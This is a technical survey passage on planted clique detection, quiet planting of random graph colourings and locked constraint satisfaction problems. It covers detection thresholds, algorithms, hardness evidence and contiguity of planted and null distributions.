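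The square of this shift is s⁴/(2n²), which equals the contribution to the variance of Z from sets that share two vertices. So for cliques below the detection limit, counting edges captures most of the little evidence there is. At s = λ√n the shift is λ²/√2, which doesn't depend on n, so the edge count does better than guessing but doesn't become more reliable as the graph grows.

**Degrees.** A vertex in a null graph has about 5,000 neighbours, with a standard deviation of 50. A clique member gains about s/2 neighbours, which is one, two or three standard deviations at the three clique sizes. Single members don't stand out, because the highest of 10,000 null degrees is typically almost four standard deviations above the mean. The clique needs about 700 vertices before every member has a higher degree than every non-member. In general, the required size is a constant multiple of √(n log n),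 as Kučera observed in 1995.

The spread of the degrees reveals much smaller cliques. Take the squared difference between each vertex's degree and the null mean, and add these up over all vertices. Each clique member raises the total by about s²/4, so planting raises it by s³/4. The standard deviation under the null is n^(3/2)/(2√2), which gives a shift of

s³/(√2 n^(3/2))

standard deviations. This equals the edge-count shift at s = √n and exceeds it for larger cliques.

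Degrees also help to locate the clique. At s = 200, the 200 vertices of highest degree include about 80 clique members, compared with four expected by chance. A member is joined to all the other members on this list and to about half of the non-members, or roughly 140 vertices. A non-member is joined to about 100, give or take 7. Classifying vertices by a cut-off between these values misplaces only a few.

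Degrees can reveal a planted clique even in graphs that are not random. In *On Finding Randomly Planted Cliques in Arbitrary Graphs*, Agrimonti, Bressan and d'Orsi (2025) plant a clique on a constant fraction of the vertices of an arbitrary graph in which no vertex is joined to almost all others. The degrees remain correlated with the clique, and a simple algorithm uses them to find a clique on a smaller constant fraction of the vertices in almost linear time.

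**Top eigenvalue.** A symmetric matrix A represents the graph, with +1 for an edge, −1 for a missing edge and 0 on the diagonal. Its top eigenvalue is the largest value of xᵀAx over all vectors x of length 1. In a null graph the eigenvalues fill the range from −2√n to 2√n, called the bulk. For n = 10,000, the top eigenvalue is therefore close to 200 and varies by only about 0.3 from graph to graph.

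Planting puts a block of ones into the matrix. A vector with equal weights on the clique members and zero elsewhere gives xᵀAx = s − 1. Small weights on other vertices, chosen to fit the random entries, increase this value further. Once s exceeds √n, the top eigenvalue leaves the bulk and moves to about

s + n/s.

At s = 200 this is about 250. When s is below √n, vectors unrelated to the clique give values just as large, and the top eigenvalue stays at the edge of the bulk.

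| Clique size s | Edge count, shift in standard deviations | Spread of degrees, shift in standard deviations | Members among the s highest degrees | Top eigenvalue (null: 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 9 | 200 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 80 | 250 |
| 300 | 6.4 | 19 | 220 | 330 |

The three tests differ most at s = 200. The edge count still misclassifies one graph in twelve, while the gap of 50 between the eigenvalues is more than a hundred times the variation under the null.

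### A planter who evens out the degrees

A careful planter can remove the first two signatures by making edges between the clique and the rest of the graph slightly less likely. Stebila describes this method, which uses one edge probability for pairs with one vertex in the clique and another for pairs with neither. For a member to have the null average of 4,999.5 neighbours at s = 200, the first probability must satisfy

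199 + 9,800 · r = 4,999.5,

so r ≈ 0.490.

Lowering this probability alone removes about 19,900 edges, whereas planting added about 9,950, so the surplus of 2.8 standard deviations becomes a deficit of the same size. The planter must therefore also raise the probability for pairs outside the clique to about 0.5002. The expected degree of every vertex and the expected edge count then match the null model, and the spread of the degrees changes by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

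These changes do not hide the eigenvalue. The correction shifts each of almost two million pairs by about 0.01 and leaves the block of ones inside the clique as it was. The top eigenvalue rises slightly, from about 248 to 251.

No choice of edges outside the clique can bring the top eigenvalue below s − 1, because the vector with equal weights on the members always attains that value. At n = 10,000, this exposes every clique with more than about 201 vertices. For smaller cliques, the planter would have to alter the random entries.

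Choosing where to plant the clique does not make it much harder to find either. In *How to hide a clique?*, Feige and Grinberg (2020) let an adversary choose the location of a clique of about √n vertices to make it hard to find, and extend the known polynomial-time algorithms to this case. But the adversary can succeed in sparser graphs. If edges have probability n^(−1/2), the adversary can plant an independent set (a set of vertices with no edges between them) of n/2 vertices so that no polynomial-time algorithm can find one that large, unless every problem in NP has a randomised polynomial-time algorithm.

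Evening out the edge count also matters more in sparse graphs. Suppose edges have a small probability p and the planter removes all edges inside a set of s vertices. The edge count reveals the set once s reaches the order of √n/p^(1/4), but the top eigenvalue reveals it only at the order of √(n/p). With n = 10,000 and p = 0.01, these are about 316 and 1,000. Kothari, Louis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Certificates for Independence Number in Semirandom Hypergraphs*, construct a planted distribution that hides independent sets of almost √(n/p) vertices from every low-degree test. With ordinary planting, such a result was known only up to √n/p^(1/4). With fair coins, p is a constant and the two orders are the same, so a careful planter gains at most a constant factor.

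### Algorithms for cliques of order √n

In 1998, Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov turned the eigenvalue test into an algorithm that finds the clique. It uses the second eigenvector of the 0/1 adjacency matrix, because the first mostly reflects the average degree. It takes the s vertices whose entries are largest in absolute value and returns all vertices joined to at least three quarters of them. They proved that this works for s ≥ 10√n.

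Deshpande and Montanari improved the constant with belief propagation, which reaches s = √(n/e), about 0.61√n. A rough calculation shows where this constant comes from. Give each vertex a score, measured in standard deviations, that is normally distributed around 0 for non-members and around μ for members. The degree is such a score, with μ = s/√n = λ. Convert each score x into a weight e^(μx − μ²/2), the likelihood ratio between member and non-member. The new score of a vertex is the total weight of its neighbours minus the total weight of its non-neighbours. In units of its own standard deviation, the new score of a member has mean

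μ_new = λ e^(μ²/2).

If λ is above 1/√e ≈ 0.607, repeating this step makes μ grow without limit, and the members separate from everyone else. At s = 100, μ goes from 1 to 1.6 to 3.9 and then to nearly 2,000. If λ is below 1/√e, μ stays bounded. At s = 50 it never exceeds about 0.6, and the scores remain only weakly informative.

Deshpande and Montanari asked whether 1/√e was a real limit for algorithms whose running time is nearly proportional to n², the number of matrix entries. Kunisky and Mao gave evidence in September 2026 that it is not. Their algorithm counts small patterns, such as paths and trees, and scores each copy as the product of its matrix entries, which are +1 or −1. In a null graph these products average to zero, but every copy inside the clique contributes +1. The edge count is the simplest case, and the spread of the degrees amounts to a signed count of paths with two edges.

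Taking all connected patterns of a chosen family with v vertices, planting shifts the total by

λ^v · √(L/v!)

standard deviations, where L is the number of patterns in the family on v labelled vertices. There are v^(v−2) labelled trees, so L/v! grows roughly like e^v, and the shift grows with v exactly when λ > 1/√e. Counting trees therefore has the same limit as belief propagation.

Kunisky and Mao lower the limit by counting connected graphs of treewidth at most 2, a richer family that is only slightly more complicated than trees. For this family, L/v! grows like 9.07^v, so cliques can be detected and recovered down to λ ≈ 0.332.

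The algorithm colours the vertices at random and counts only copies whose vertices all have different colours. It can do this step by step, whereas counting every copy directly would take too long. With fast matrix multiplication, the running time for the richer family is about n^2.37. This would fall to nearly n² if two n × n matrices could be multiplied in nearly n² time, as many researchers conjecture.

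| Method | Smallest clique | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Highest degrees (Kučera) | constant · √(n log n) | n² |
| Second eigenvector (Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov) | 10√n | n³ |
| Belief propagation (Deshpande and Montanari) | 0.61√n | n² log n |
| Signed counts, treewidth 2 (Kunisky and Mao) | 0.332√n | about n^2.37 |

These limits hold for very large graphs. The theorem on signed counts applies only when v is at most log n/(5 log log n), which is less than one vertex at n = 10,000.

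Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov also showed how to find planted cliques whose size is any constant multiple of √n. The neighbours of a clique member form a graph about half the size that contains the rest of the clique, so restricting the search to them raises λ by a factor of about √2. A random vertex is in the clique with probability s/n, so an algorithm has to try about √n/λ vertices to find a member. Each further halving multiplies the running time by about √n.

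Kunisky and Mao speed this up by handling many starting vertices at once with matrix multiplication. For small λ, the exponent of n in their running time is at most log₂(1/λ) + 0.978. At λ ≈ 0.107, the exponent is 3.72, down from 4.5 for earlier methods.

### Slow search below √n

Starting from clique members also works for cliques much smaller than √n, but the number of starting vertices has to grow with n. The simplest version tries every set of 2 log₂ n vertices and, if the set is a clique, adds all vertices joined to every vertex in it. When all the chosen vertices belong to the planted clique, a given vertex outside the clique is joined to all of them with probability 1/n², so the added vertices are almost surely the rest of the planted clique.

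There are at most n^(2 log₂ n) sets to try, so the search takes quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the exponent grows only as fast as log n. The same method therefore works for every clique size above the detection limit.

The growth of the exponent matters little for graphs of moderate size. With n = 10,000 and s = 40, λ is 0.4, below the limit for belief propagation. The common neighbours of two clique members form a graph of about 2,500 vertices in which λ is about 0.75, above the limit. About one pair of vertices in 64,000 lies inside the clique, so a computer could try every pair.

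### Evidence that efficient algorithms fail below √n

The planted clique conjecture states that no polynomial-time algorithm detects planted cliques of size n^(1/2 − ε) with vanishing error, for any fixed ε > 0. If true, such cliques are computationally quiet, although efficient tests can still do slightly better than guessing. For a clique of size s, counting edges gives an advantage of order s²/n. Researchers have used versions of the conjecture to argue that other problems are hard, including finding hidden communities in networks and sparse patterns in high-dimensional data.

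The oldest evidence is Jerrum's 1992 analysis of the Metropolis process, which moves from clique to clique. At each step, the process picks a random vertex. It adds the vertex if it is joined to every vertex in the current clique, and removes it with a fixed probability if it is already in the clique. In the long run, this favours larger cliques. Jerrum proved that, from at least some starting points, the process takes more than polynomial time to reach a clique of size (1 + ε) log₂ n, even if the graph contains a planted clique of size n^(1/2 − δ).

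This is weak evidence, because the process also fails at sizes of order √n, where other algorithms succeed. *Optimal Hardness of Online Algorithms for Large Independent Sets* (2025) raises the related objection that a modified process, which starts from the full set of vertices, does recover planted cliques of order √n. The original process may therefore fail because of its design rather than because the problem is hard.

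Stronger evidence comes from the sum-of-squares method, a family of convex optimisation algorithms that includes many standard techniques. At level d, it looks for an algebraic proof, using polynomials of degree d, that the graph has no clique of size s. This takes time n^(O(d)). Barak and colleagues proved that in null graphs the method cannot rule out cliques of size up to

n^(1/2 − c√(d/log n)),

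where c is a constant. Since no such proof exists for a planted graph either, the method returns the same answer for both.

Kunisky and Mao point out that this bound is slightly below √n. For a fixed level d, it equals √n divided by e^(c√(d log n)), a factor that grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any power of n. The bound therefore does not exclude success at s = √n/log n, for example, but it covers all sizes up to n^(1/2 − ε), as the conjecture requires.

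Similar results hold for low-degree tests and for statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through estimated averages. None of these results covers every polynomial-time algorithm. This matters because a problem that defeats one algorithm may be easy for another. WalkSAT, for example, fails on XOR formulas that linear algebra solves quickly. In September 2026, Kunisky and Mao knew of no comparable shortcut for cliques.

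A proof of the conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find the largest clique in any graph. The question was still open in early December 2026, according to the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI's models had proved a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, false that October. Under this hypothesis, solving 3-SAT in the worst case takes time exponential in the number of variables. Disproving it does not settle the planted clique conjecture, which concerns typical graphs and the much finer distinction between polynomial and quasi-polynomial time.

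## Quiet planting of graph colourings below the condensation threshold

The most obvious way to plant a graph colouring is to colour the vertices at random and join only vertices of different colours. This method is already quiet over a wide range of densities. Krzakala and Zdeborová calculated in 2009 that the resulting graphs share the typical properties of random graphs with no planted colouring up to a certain average degree, and that the planted colouring remains hard to find well beyond that degree.

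Unlike in the planted clique problem, vertex degrees give no evidence of planting. A vertex of any colour can connect to about n(1 − 1/q) others, so its number of neighbours has the same Poisson distribution with mean d as in a null graph. Both kinds of graph also look like a tree around almost every vertex. All trees with the same number of vertices have equally many colourings, so planting, which weights graphs by Z, does not favour one tree over another. Evidence of planting can therefore come only from cycles, and a sparse random graph has few short ones.

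### Why hints about the planted colours fade

Belief propagation can detect evidence spread over many long cycles. Krzakala and Zdeborová worked out how its uniform messages, which give every colour probability 1/q, change in response to a small hint about the planted colours.

Suppose that every message leans slightly towards the truth. It gives the sender's planted colour probability 1/q + ε and each other colour 1/q − ε/(q−1). Now take a vertex u whose planted colour is red. None of its neighbours is red, so each of them gives red a probability that is too low by ε/(q−1). Near the uniform messages, the update rule turns a change in one incoming probability into −1/(q−1) times that change in the outgoing one. Each neighbour thus raises u's own probability of red by ε/(q−1)². Besides the recipient of the message, u has d neighbours on average, so after one round the lean is

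ε_new = ε · d/(q−1)².

The hint fades if d is below (q−1)² and grows if d is above it. With five colours, the boundary is 16. At d = 14, each round multiplies the hint by 0.875, so about 7 per cent remains after 20 rounds. At d = 20, each round multiplies it by 1.25 until the messages settle near the planted colouring.

As long as the hint fades, the planted colouring does not affect the uniform messages, and everything computed from them depends only on q and d. Krzakala and Zdeborová found that this extends to the finer structure of the colourings. The equations that describe groups of similar colourings have only one non-trivial solution independent of the planted colouring, and it is the same as for null graphs. A planted graph is therefore like a null graph with an extra group of colourings around the planted one, plus copies of that group with the colours relabelled. Whether these extra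 groups reveal the planting depends on how many colourings they contain.

### The four thresholds

A cluster is a set of colourings connected by steps that each recolour a small number of vertices. In *Phase Transitions in the Coloring of Random Graphs*, Zdeborová and Krząkała (2007) calculated how the clusters of null graphs change as edges are added. The first three thresholds below come from that paper, and the fourth comes from the stability calculation.

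- **Clustering threshold:** a single cluster containing almost all colourings breaks up into exponentially many, each with an exponentially small share of the total.
- **Condensation threshold:** a few clusters come to hold most of the colourings, and Z falls exponentially below its average.
- **Colourability threshold:** the last colourings of null graphs disappear.
- **Spinodal threshold:** at d = (q−1)², belief propagation from a random start begins to drift towards the planted colouring.

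For four and five colours, the thresholds divide planted graphs as follows.

| Range | Four colours | Five colours | Colourings of the planted graph | Quiet? | Can the planted colouring be found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below clustering | below 8.35 | below 12.84 | almost all in one cluster | yes | no |
| Clustering to condensation | 8.35 to 8.46 | 12.84 to 13.23 | exponentially many clusters, the planted one typical | yes | no |
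| Condensation to colourability | 8.46 to 8.90 | 13.23 to 13.67 | more in the planted cluster than in all others together | no | in principle, but no known efficient algorithm |
| Colourability to spinodal | 8.90 to 9 | 13.67 to 16 | only the planted cluster | no | in principle, but no known efficient algorithm |
| Above spinodal | above 9 | above 16 | only the planted cluster | no | yes, efficiently |

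Finding the planted colouring here means producing a colouring that agrees with it on clearly more vertices than a random guess would. Exact recovery is impossible at any fixed average degree, because some vertices have no neighbours and could have any colour.

In the first two ranges, nothing distinguishes the planted colouring from exponentially many others. A solver may find a colouring, but that colouring will almost certainly be unrelated to the planted one. Between clustering and condensation, belief propagation stays near any typical colouring it starts from, so this behaviour does not identify the planted one.

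The range in which the planted colouring is detectable but hard to find widens quickly with the number of colours q, because the spinodal threshold grows like q² and the colourability threshold like 2q ln q. With ten colours, condensation occurs at 42.5, colourability ends at 42.9, and the spinodal threshold is 81.

### Where the typical number of colourings falls below the average

With many colours, a short calculation gives the location of the condensation threshold. Writing the average degree as d = (2q−1) ln q − a turns the formula for the average number of colourings, qⁿ(1 − 1/q)^(dn/2), into

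ln E[Z] ≈ n · a/(2q).

The next step is to estimate the size of the planted cluster. At these densities, a vertex has on average about 2 ln q neighbours of each colour other than its own. The probability that it has none of a particular colour is e^(−2 ln q) = 1/q². There are q − 1 colours it might switch to, so about one vertex in q has a second colour available. Each of these vertices doubles the number of colourings in the cluster, which gives

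ln(cluster size) ≈ n · (ln 2)/q.

A planted graph and its colouring are a nearly uniform draw from all pairs of a graph and a colouring, so clusters of this size account for most of E[Z]. Dividing E[Z] by the cluster size therefore gives the average number of such clusters in a null graph:

e^(n(a − 2 ln 2)/(2q)).

While a is above 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39, the average number of clusters like the planted one in a null graph is exponentially large. The planted cluster is then one of many, and Z is close to its average on the exponential scale. Adding edges lowers a, and once a is below 2 ln 2, the average number of such clusters is exponentially small, so almost every null graph has none. The rare graphs that do contain one contribute most of E[Z], and the typical Z drops below E[Z]. Null graphs still contain smaller clusters until a = 1, where they stop being colourable. The two thresholds are about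 0.39 apart, close to the 0.44 that Zdeborová and Krząkała found for five colours.

Planting stops being quiet at the condensation threshold because it creates a large cluster of colourings whether or not null graphs have any. Above the threshold, a planted graph has at least e^(n(ln 2)/q) colourings, which is exponentially more than E[Z], whereas a typical null graph has exponentially fewer than E[Z]. Anyone able to count colourings could therefore tell the two apart with vanishing error.

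The gap between the typical and average number of colourings is easiest to see beyond the colourability threshold. With five colours and d = 14, the average is still about e^(0.047n), although almost every large null graph has no colourings.

### Experiments with five colours

Krzakala and Zdeborová tested these predictions on planted 5-colouring graphs with 100,000 vertices. When they started belief propagation from the planted colouring, it converged to the uniform messages below the clustering threshold and stayed near the planted colouring above it. When they started it from random messages, it reached the planted colouring only above degree 16.

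They also ran Walk-COL, a local search algorithm modelled on WalkSAT. It picks a vertex that has the same colour as one of its neighbours and gives it a random new colour. If this reduces the number of vertices in conflict, the algorithm keeps the change. Otherwise, it keeps it only with a small probability. Below the colourability threshold, the share of edges in conflict fell at the same rate on planted and null graphs. This held even between the condensation and colourability thresholds, where the planted cluster contains most of the colourings. One would expect this if the search never finds that cluster.

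Between the colourability and spinodal thresholds, Krzakala and Zdeborová tried Walk-COL, simulated annealing and two solvers based on belief propagation. None found a colouring in polynomial time. This is evidence about the solvers of 2009 and doesn't prove that the problem is hard.

Simulated annealing shows what changes at the spinodal threshold. This method allows conflicts at first and suppresses them more and more strongly as it lowers a temperature T. If each conflicting edge costs one unit of energy, the uniform state becomes unstable towards the planted colouring below

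T = 1 / ln[(d + q − 1)/(d − (q−1)²)].

For five colours and d = 20, this temperature is 1/ln 6 ≈ 0.56. Krzakala and Zdeborová annealed such a graph with 500,000 vertices, lowering the temperature by 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per sweep through the graph. When cooling was too fast, the search got stuck in states with conflicts and did not reach the planted colouring, much as a liquid cooled quickly turns to glass instead of crystallising. When cooling was slow enough, the search moved to the planted colouring at the predicted temperature.

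Slower cooling does not help below degree 16, because the uniform state remains stable down to zero temperature. The barriers around it grow in proportion to n, so local algorithms cannot cross them in any reasonable time.

### Frozen vertices and the difficulty of colouring

A quietly planted graph is not necessarily hard to colour. The 2007 Walk-COL runs with three and four colours coloured null graphs beyond the clustering threshold in time proportional to n. Belief propagation with decimation also succeeded beyond the condensation threshold. Decimation repeatedly fixes the colour of the vertex with the most lopsided probabilities and reruns belief propagation.

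Zdeborová and Krząkała suggested that difficulty begins at another threshold, freezing. A vertex is frozen in a cluster if it has the same colour in every colouring of that cluster. Above the freezing threshold, the clusters that hold most colourings contain a positive fraction of frozen vertices. Adding a single edge between two vertices frozen in the same colour rules out every colouring in the cluster. On large graphs, known algorithms seemed to find only colourings from clusters without frozen vertices.

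In null graphs, freezing occurs at average degree 8.83 with four colours and 13.55 with five. Both values are above the condensation threshold, so quietly planted graphs with four or five colours are probably easy to colour. With nine or more colours, freezing occurs below condensation. With ten colours it occurs at 41.5, one below condensation, and when the number of colours q is very large it occurs near q ln q, about half the condensation degree. Planted graphs with average degrees between freezing and condensation are quiet and also appear hard to colour.

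In *The condensation phase transition in random graph coloring*, Bapst, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues (2014) discuss using planting in cryptography as a one-way function, one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Generating a planted graph from a colouring is quick, but recovering any colouring from the graph should be as hard as colouring a random graph with no planted colouring. This argument requires planted and unplanted graphs to be interchangeable, so it applies only up to the condensation threshold.

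The planted cluster freezes at a different degree from the clusters that dominate a null graph, because above condensation it is larger than they are. For five colours, it is predicted to freeze at degree 14.04. Krzakala and Zdeborová checked this on a graph with 100,000 vertices by starting from the planted colouring and repeatedly marking vertices as free when their neighbours no longer forced their colour. The share of vertices that stayed frozen matched the prediction.

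### Three colours leave no hard region

With three colours, the clustering, condensation and spinodal thresholds are all at degree 4. Planting is quiet below this degree. Belief propagation starts to drift towards the planted colouring as soon as finding it becomes possible, so efficient algorithms can find it above degree 4.

Three and four colours behave differently because their clusters form differently. With four colours, the planted cluster is already well separated when it first appears at average degree 8.35, while the uniform messages remain stable up to degree 9. Between these degrees, belief propagation has two stable outcomes, and a random start leads to the uniform one. With three colours, clusters emerge gradually from the uniform state. At degree 4, two random colourings from the same cluster agree on a third of the vertices, as expected by chance, and their agreement grows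 smoothly as the degree increases. The planted outcome replaces the uniform one just as the uniform one becomes unstable.

*Phase Transitions and Computational Difficulty in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2007) points out that, with three colours, the colourings of a null graph condense as soon as they cluster. Null graphs stay 3-colourable up to about degree 4.69, so between degrees 4 and 4.69 an efficient algorithm can tell planted graphs from null graphs even though both have 3-colourings.

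### Calculations and theorems

The numerical thresholds come from the cavity method, a technique from physics that removes a vertex from the graph and assumes that the colours of its former neighbours are nearly independent. The method is systematic but not rigorous. Mathematicians have since proved many of its predictions, but not all.

The condensation threshold has the firmest support. Bapst and colleagues proved in 2014 that it lies exactly where the cavity method predicts if the number of colours exceeds some very large constant. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues removed this restriction in 2016. The cavity formula is an optimisation over probability distributions, and the value 4 for three colours was still a conjecture in their paper. These theorems concern Z on the exponential scale, so contiguity, the stronger form of equivalence, needs separate proofs.

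Coja-Oghlan and colleagues also determined when the planted colouring can be partly recovered, in a version of the problem where a small share of edges joins vertices of the same colour. Below that version's condensation threshold, no algorithm can find a colouring that agrees with the planted one better than chance, however long it runs. Above the threshold, some algorithm can, though it may need exponential time.

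Less is known about clustering. Physicists calculated that it begins at the reconstruction threshold, the degree above which the colours of distant vertices still carry information about the colour of a given vertex. Montanari, Restrepo and Tetali (2009), in *Reconstruction and Clustering in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, extended results on reconstruction from random trees to colourings of random graphs. For several other problems, they proved that clustering and reconstruction begin at nearly the same density when each constraint involves many variables. Whether colouring has a sharp clustering threshold remained open. *Constraining the clustering transition for colorings of sparse random graphs* proves that any such threshold occurs at no more than about 1.5 d/ln d colours, while the cavity prediction is close to d/ln d.

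Coja-Oghlan and colleagues credit Abbe and Sandon with proving that efficient algorithms succeed above the spinodal threshold, again when a few edges may break the rule. No one has proved that all efficient algorithms fail below it. According to *On statistical inference when fixed points of belief propagation are unstable* (2021), Krzakala and Zdeborová first proposed that planted graphs below the threshold are computationally indistinguishable from null ones. Later papers often call this boundary the Kesten–Stigum threshold, after a result about information passing down random trees.

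### Locked problems and single solutions

The same reasoning applies to other problems in which belief propagation has a uniform solution. Examples include hypergraph bicolouring, where every group of k vertices joined by a hyperedge must contain both colours, and problems in which all constraints have the same form and every variable appears in equally many of them. Ordinary k-SAT is an exception, as Zdeborová and Krzakala explain in their 2015 review. A variable that appears mostly without negation is more likely to be true, so the messages differ between variables, and planting quietly requires giving solutions different weights.

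Quiet planting goes further in locked problems than in colouring. A constraint is locked if, once it is satisfied, changing any one of its variables violates it. A problem is locked if all its constraints are locked and every variable appears in at least two of them. In 2-in-4 SAT, for example, exactly two of the four variables in each constraint must be true. Changing one variable in a solution forces another to change in every constraint they share, and these changes force more through much of the instance. Above a fairly low density, each solution therefore forms its own cluster.

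Clusters with a single solution remove the early condensation seen in colouring. A planted solution adds only itself (and, where the constraints treat true and false alike, its complement), so it cannot outnumber the rest while null instances have exponentially many solutions. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2009), in *Quiet Planting in the Locked Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, concluded that planting stays quiet all the way to the satisfiability threshold. Let d now be the average number of constraints in which a variable appears. Of the 16 assignments to four variables, six satisfy a 2-in-4 constraint, and there are dn/4 constraints, so

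ln E[Z] ≈ n · [ln 2 + (d/4) ln(6/16)].

This reaches zero at d ≈ 2.83, which is the satisfiability threshold.

The spinodal threshold depends on how strongly two variables in the same constraint are correlated. Score true as +1 and false as −1, and let ρ be the average product of the scores of two variables in a satisfied constraint. The uniform messages become unstable when

(k − 1) · g · ρ² = 1,

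where g is the average number of further constraints on a variable reached through one constraint. In 2-in-4 SAT, ρ = −1/3, so g must reach 3. If each constraint instead requires two or four of six variables to be true, ρ is only −1/15, and g must reach 45. The table gives thresholds for random instances in which the number of constraints per variable follows a Poisson distribution without the values 0 and 1.

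| Number of true variables required | Solutions become isolated | Satisfiability | Spinodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 2.51 | 2.83 | 3.43 |
| 3 of 6 | 2.86 | 3.58 | 5.14 |
| 2 or 4 of 6 | 3.26 | 5.49 | 45.0 |
| 1 or 3 of 4 | 2.86 | 4 | none |

Known local and message-passing algorithms fail at densities between the values in the first and last columns. The problem in the last row has ρ = 0, so the uniform messages are stable at every density. Linear algebra still solves it quickly because each constraint is an XOR equation.

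Beyond the satisfiability threshold, the planted solution is almost surely the only one, except for its complement when that is also a solution. Zdeborová and Krzakala ruled out other solutions for problems that require a fixed number of true variables, with each variable in exactly d ≥ 3 constraints. As part of this argument, they numerically evaluated a formula for the expected number of solutions far from the planted one and found that number to be exponentially small.

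There is a proof that no other solution lies nearby. Suppose another solution differs in a small set of N variables. In a random instance, such a set touches almost (d − 1)N constraints. Each of these must contain at least two changed variables, which requires almost 2(d − 1)N connections, but the N variables have only dN.

Planting is also closer to conditioning on satisfiability when instances have a single solution. Planting normally makes instances with many solutions more likely, but this bias disappears if all satisfiable instances have the same number of solutions. Zdeborová and Krzakala therefore conjectured that planted locked instances match the rare satisfiable instances from the null model, even above the satisfiability threshold. They did not expect this for colouring, because the rare colourable graphs have different numbers of colourings.

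Instances with a unique solution are useful for testing quantum annealers, but researchers previously needed exponential-time searches to produce them. Planting a locked problem produces them directly, and the density determines whether they are hard. In 2-in-4 SAT, they are hard for known algorithms at densities between 2.83 and 3.43 and easy above that. Zdeborová and Krzakala tested the upper boundary with 5,000 planted instances at each size and density. From a random start, belief propagation ended near the uniform messages, at the planted solution, or at its complement. It began to find the planted solution around 3.43, where it also took longest to converge.

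## Contiguity of planted and random graphs

The cavity method predicts that planted and null graphs have the same typical properties below the condensation threshold. Mathematicians have proved this in the form of contiguity, which guarantees that events that almost never happen in planted graphs also almost never happen in null graphs. Two-sided contiguity also guarantees the reverse.

### What contiguity guarantees

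The null distribution is contiguous with respect to the planted one if every event whose probability tends to zero under the planted distribution as n grows also has probability tending to zero under the null distribution. If the reverse also holds, the two distributions are mutually contiguous.

Distributions can be contiguous under either version without being close. Suppose we toss a coin n times with probability of heads 1/2 + 1/√n instead of 1/2. This adds √n heads on average, which is two standard deviations for every n. A test with a cut-off halfway between the two means errs about 16 per cent of the time on either coin, and more tosses don't help. The total variation distance stays near 0.68, yet the two distributions are mutually contiguous. If the probability of heads were fixed at 0.6, the shift measured in standard deviations would grow with n, and contiguity would fail.

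Contiguity can also hold in one direction only. To generate a random graph in which every vertex has exactly d neighbours, one can give each vertex d half-edges and pair them at random. The result may contain loops or double edges. As D'Ascenzo and Michielan (2026) recall in *Maximum edge overlap between independent random regular graphs*, the probability that it contains neither tends to e^(−(d²−1)/4), about 13.5 per cent for d = 3. Because this limit is positive, an event that almost never happens in the pairing model almost never happens among its simple graphs. The reverse fails, because a loop or double edge never occurs in a simple graph but appears in about 86.5 per cent of paired graphs when d = 3.

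Strong detection requires a test that returns "null" on almost all null graphs and almost no planted ones, and contiguity in either direction rules this out. Mutual contiguity also rules out any test that raises almost no false alarms but still catches a fixed share of the planted graphs. Contiguity in only one direction may allow such a test, such as looking for loops in the pairing model.

Planting multiplies the probability of each graph by Z/E[Z], so both directions depend on how Z behaves. Suppose that Z is at least ε times its average in all but a share η of null graphs. Then every event A satisfies

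null probability of A ≤ η + (planted probability of A)/ε.

If the number of solutions Z is at least a tenth of its average in 99 per cent of null graphs, an event with planted probability 0.001 has null probability at most 0.02. Conversely, events that are rare in the null model are also rare in the planted model only if planting has a negligible probability of producing the rare null graphs with extremely many solutions.

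### The planting trick

Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan wanted to know what surrounds a typical colouring of a random graph. They studied a planted graph with its planted colouring, which is easier to analyse, and transferred the conclusions to a null graph with a random colouring.

They also show that when d is below (1 − ε) q ln q and there are many colours, any vertex can take any colour after changes to only a vanishing share of the others. Giving a vertex a new colour creates conflicts with its neighbours of that colour, which then need new colours and may create further conflicts. In a planted graph, the number of neighbours a vertex has in any other colour class is roughly Poisson with mean d/(q − 1). A given colour is therefore free with probability about q^(ε−1), and a vertex has about q^ε free colours. When q is large, this is enough for the conflicts to die out quickly.

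Above (1 + ε) q ln q, the trick instead shows that almost every vertex in a typical colouring is rigid, meaning that changing its colour requires recolouring at least a constant fraction of all vertices. From there up to (2 − ε) q ln q, the colourings also split into exponentially many clusters.

In its original form, the trick could transfer only conclusions that fail with exponentially small probability under planting. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan knew that ln Z differs from ln E[Z] by less than some function f(n) that grows more slowly than n. Z could therefore still lie below its average by a factor of e^(f(n)), and the inequality above becomes

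null probability of A ≤ η + e^(f(n)) · (planted probability of A).

If f(n) were √n, the factor for n = 10,000 would be e^100. A failure probability of one in a million under planting would then imply nothing about null graphs.

They proved a better bound, that Z is at least a constant fraction of its average, but only for a fraction of null graphs that does not vanish as n grows. They used a theorem on sharp thresholds to extend the result to almost all null graphs, which weakened the bound by the factor e^(f(n)). Bapst and colleagues point out that such an argument cannot exclude a case where Z is three times its average in a third of all graphs and e^(n^0.99) times smaller than its average in the rest.

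This requirement complicated the proofs. Unusual local features, such as a vertex of very high degree, can invalidate an argument with small but not exponentially small probability. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan therefore let the transfer theorem assume any property already known to hold in almost all null graphs, for example that no vertex has more than (ln n)² neighbours. The requirement also weakened some conclusions. Recolouring a vertex takes only about log n changes, but they could show this only with probability bounded away from zero, not close to 1.

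### How cycles change the number of colourings

In 2014, Bapst and colleagues removed the need for exponentially small probabilities with two theorems about graphs with dn/2 edges:

- **Concentration:** the difference between ln Z and ln E[Z] stays bounded as n grows. More precisely, it almost surely stays below any function of n that tends to infinity, however slowly.
- **Contiguity:** a null graph with a random colouring is contiguous with respect to a planted graph with its planted colouring.

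Both theorems hold for every q ≥ 3 when d is at most 2(q − 1) ln(q − 1). If q exceeds some large constant, they hold for d up to the condensation threshold.

One might expect much larger fluctuations, because moving a single edge can change Z by a constant factor and the size of the largest connected component varies by about √n. But most of this variation has no effect on the number of colourings. A graph with n vertices, m edges and no cycles has exactly

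qⁿ(1 − 1/q)^m

colourings, whatever its shape. With the number of edges fixed, only cycles can make a difference.

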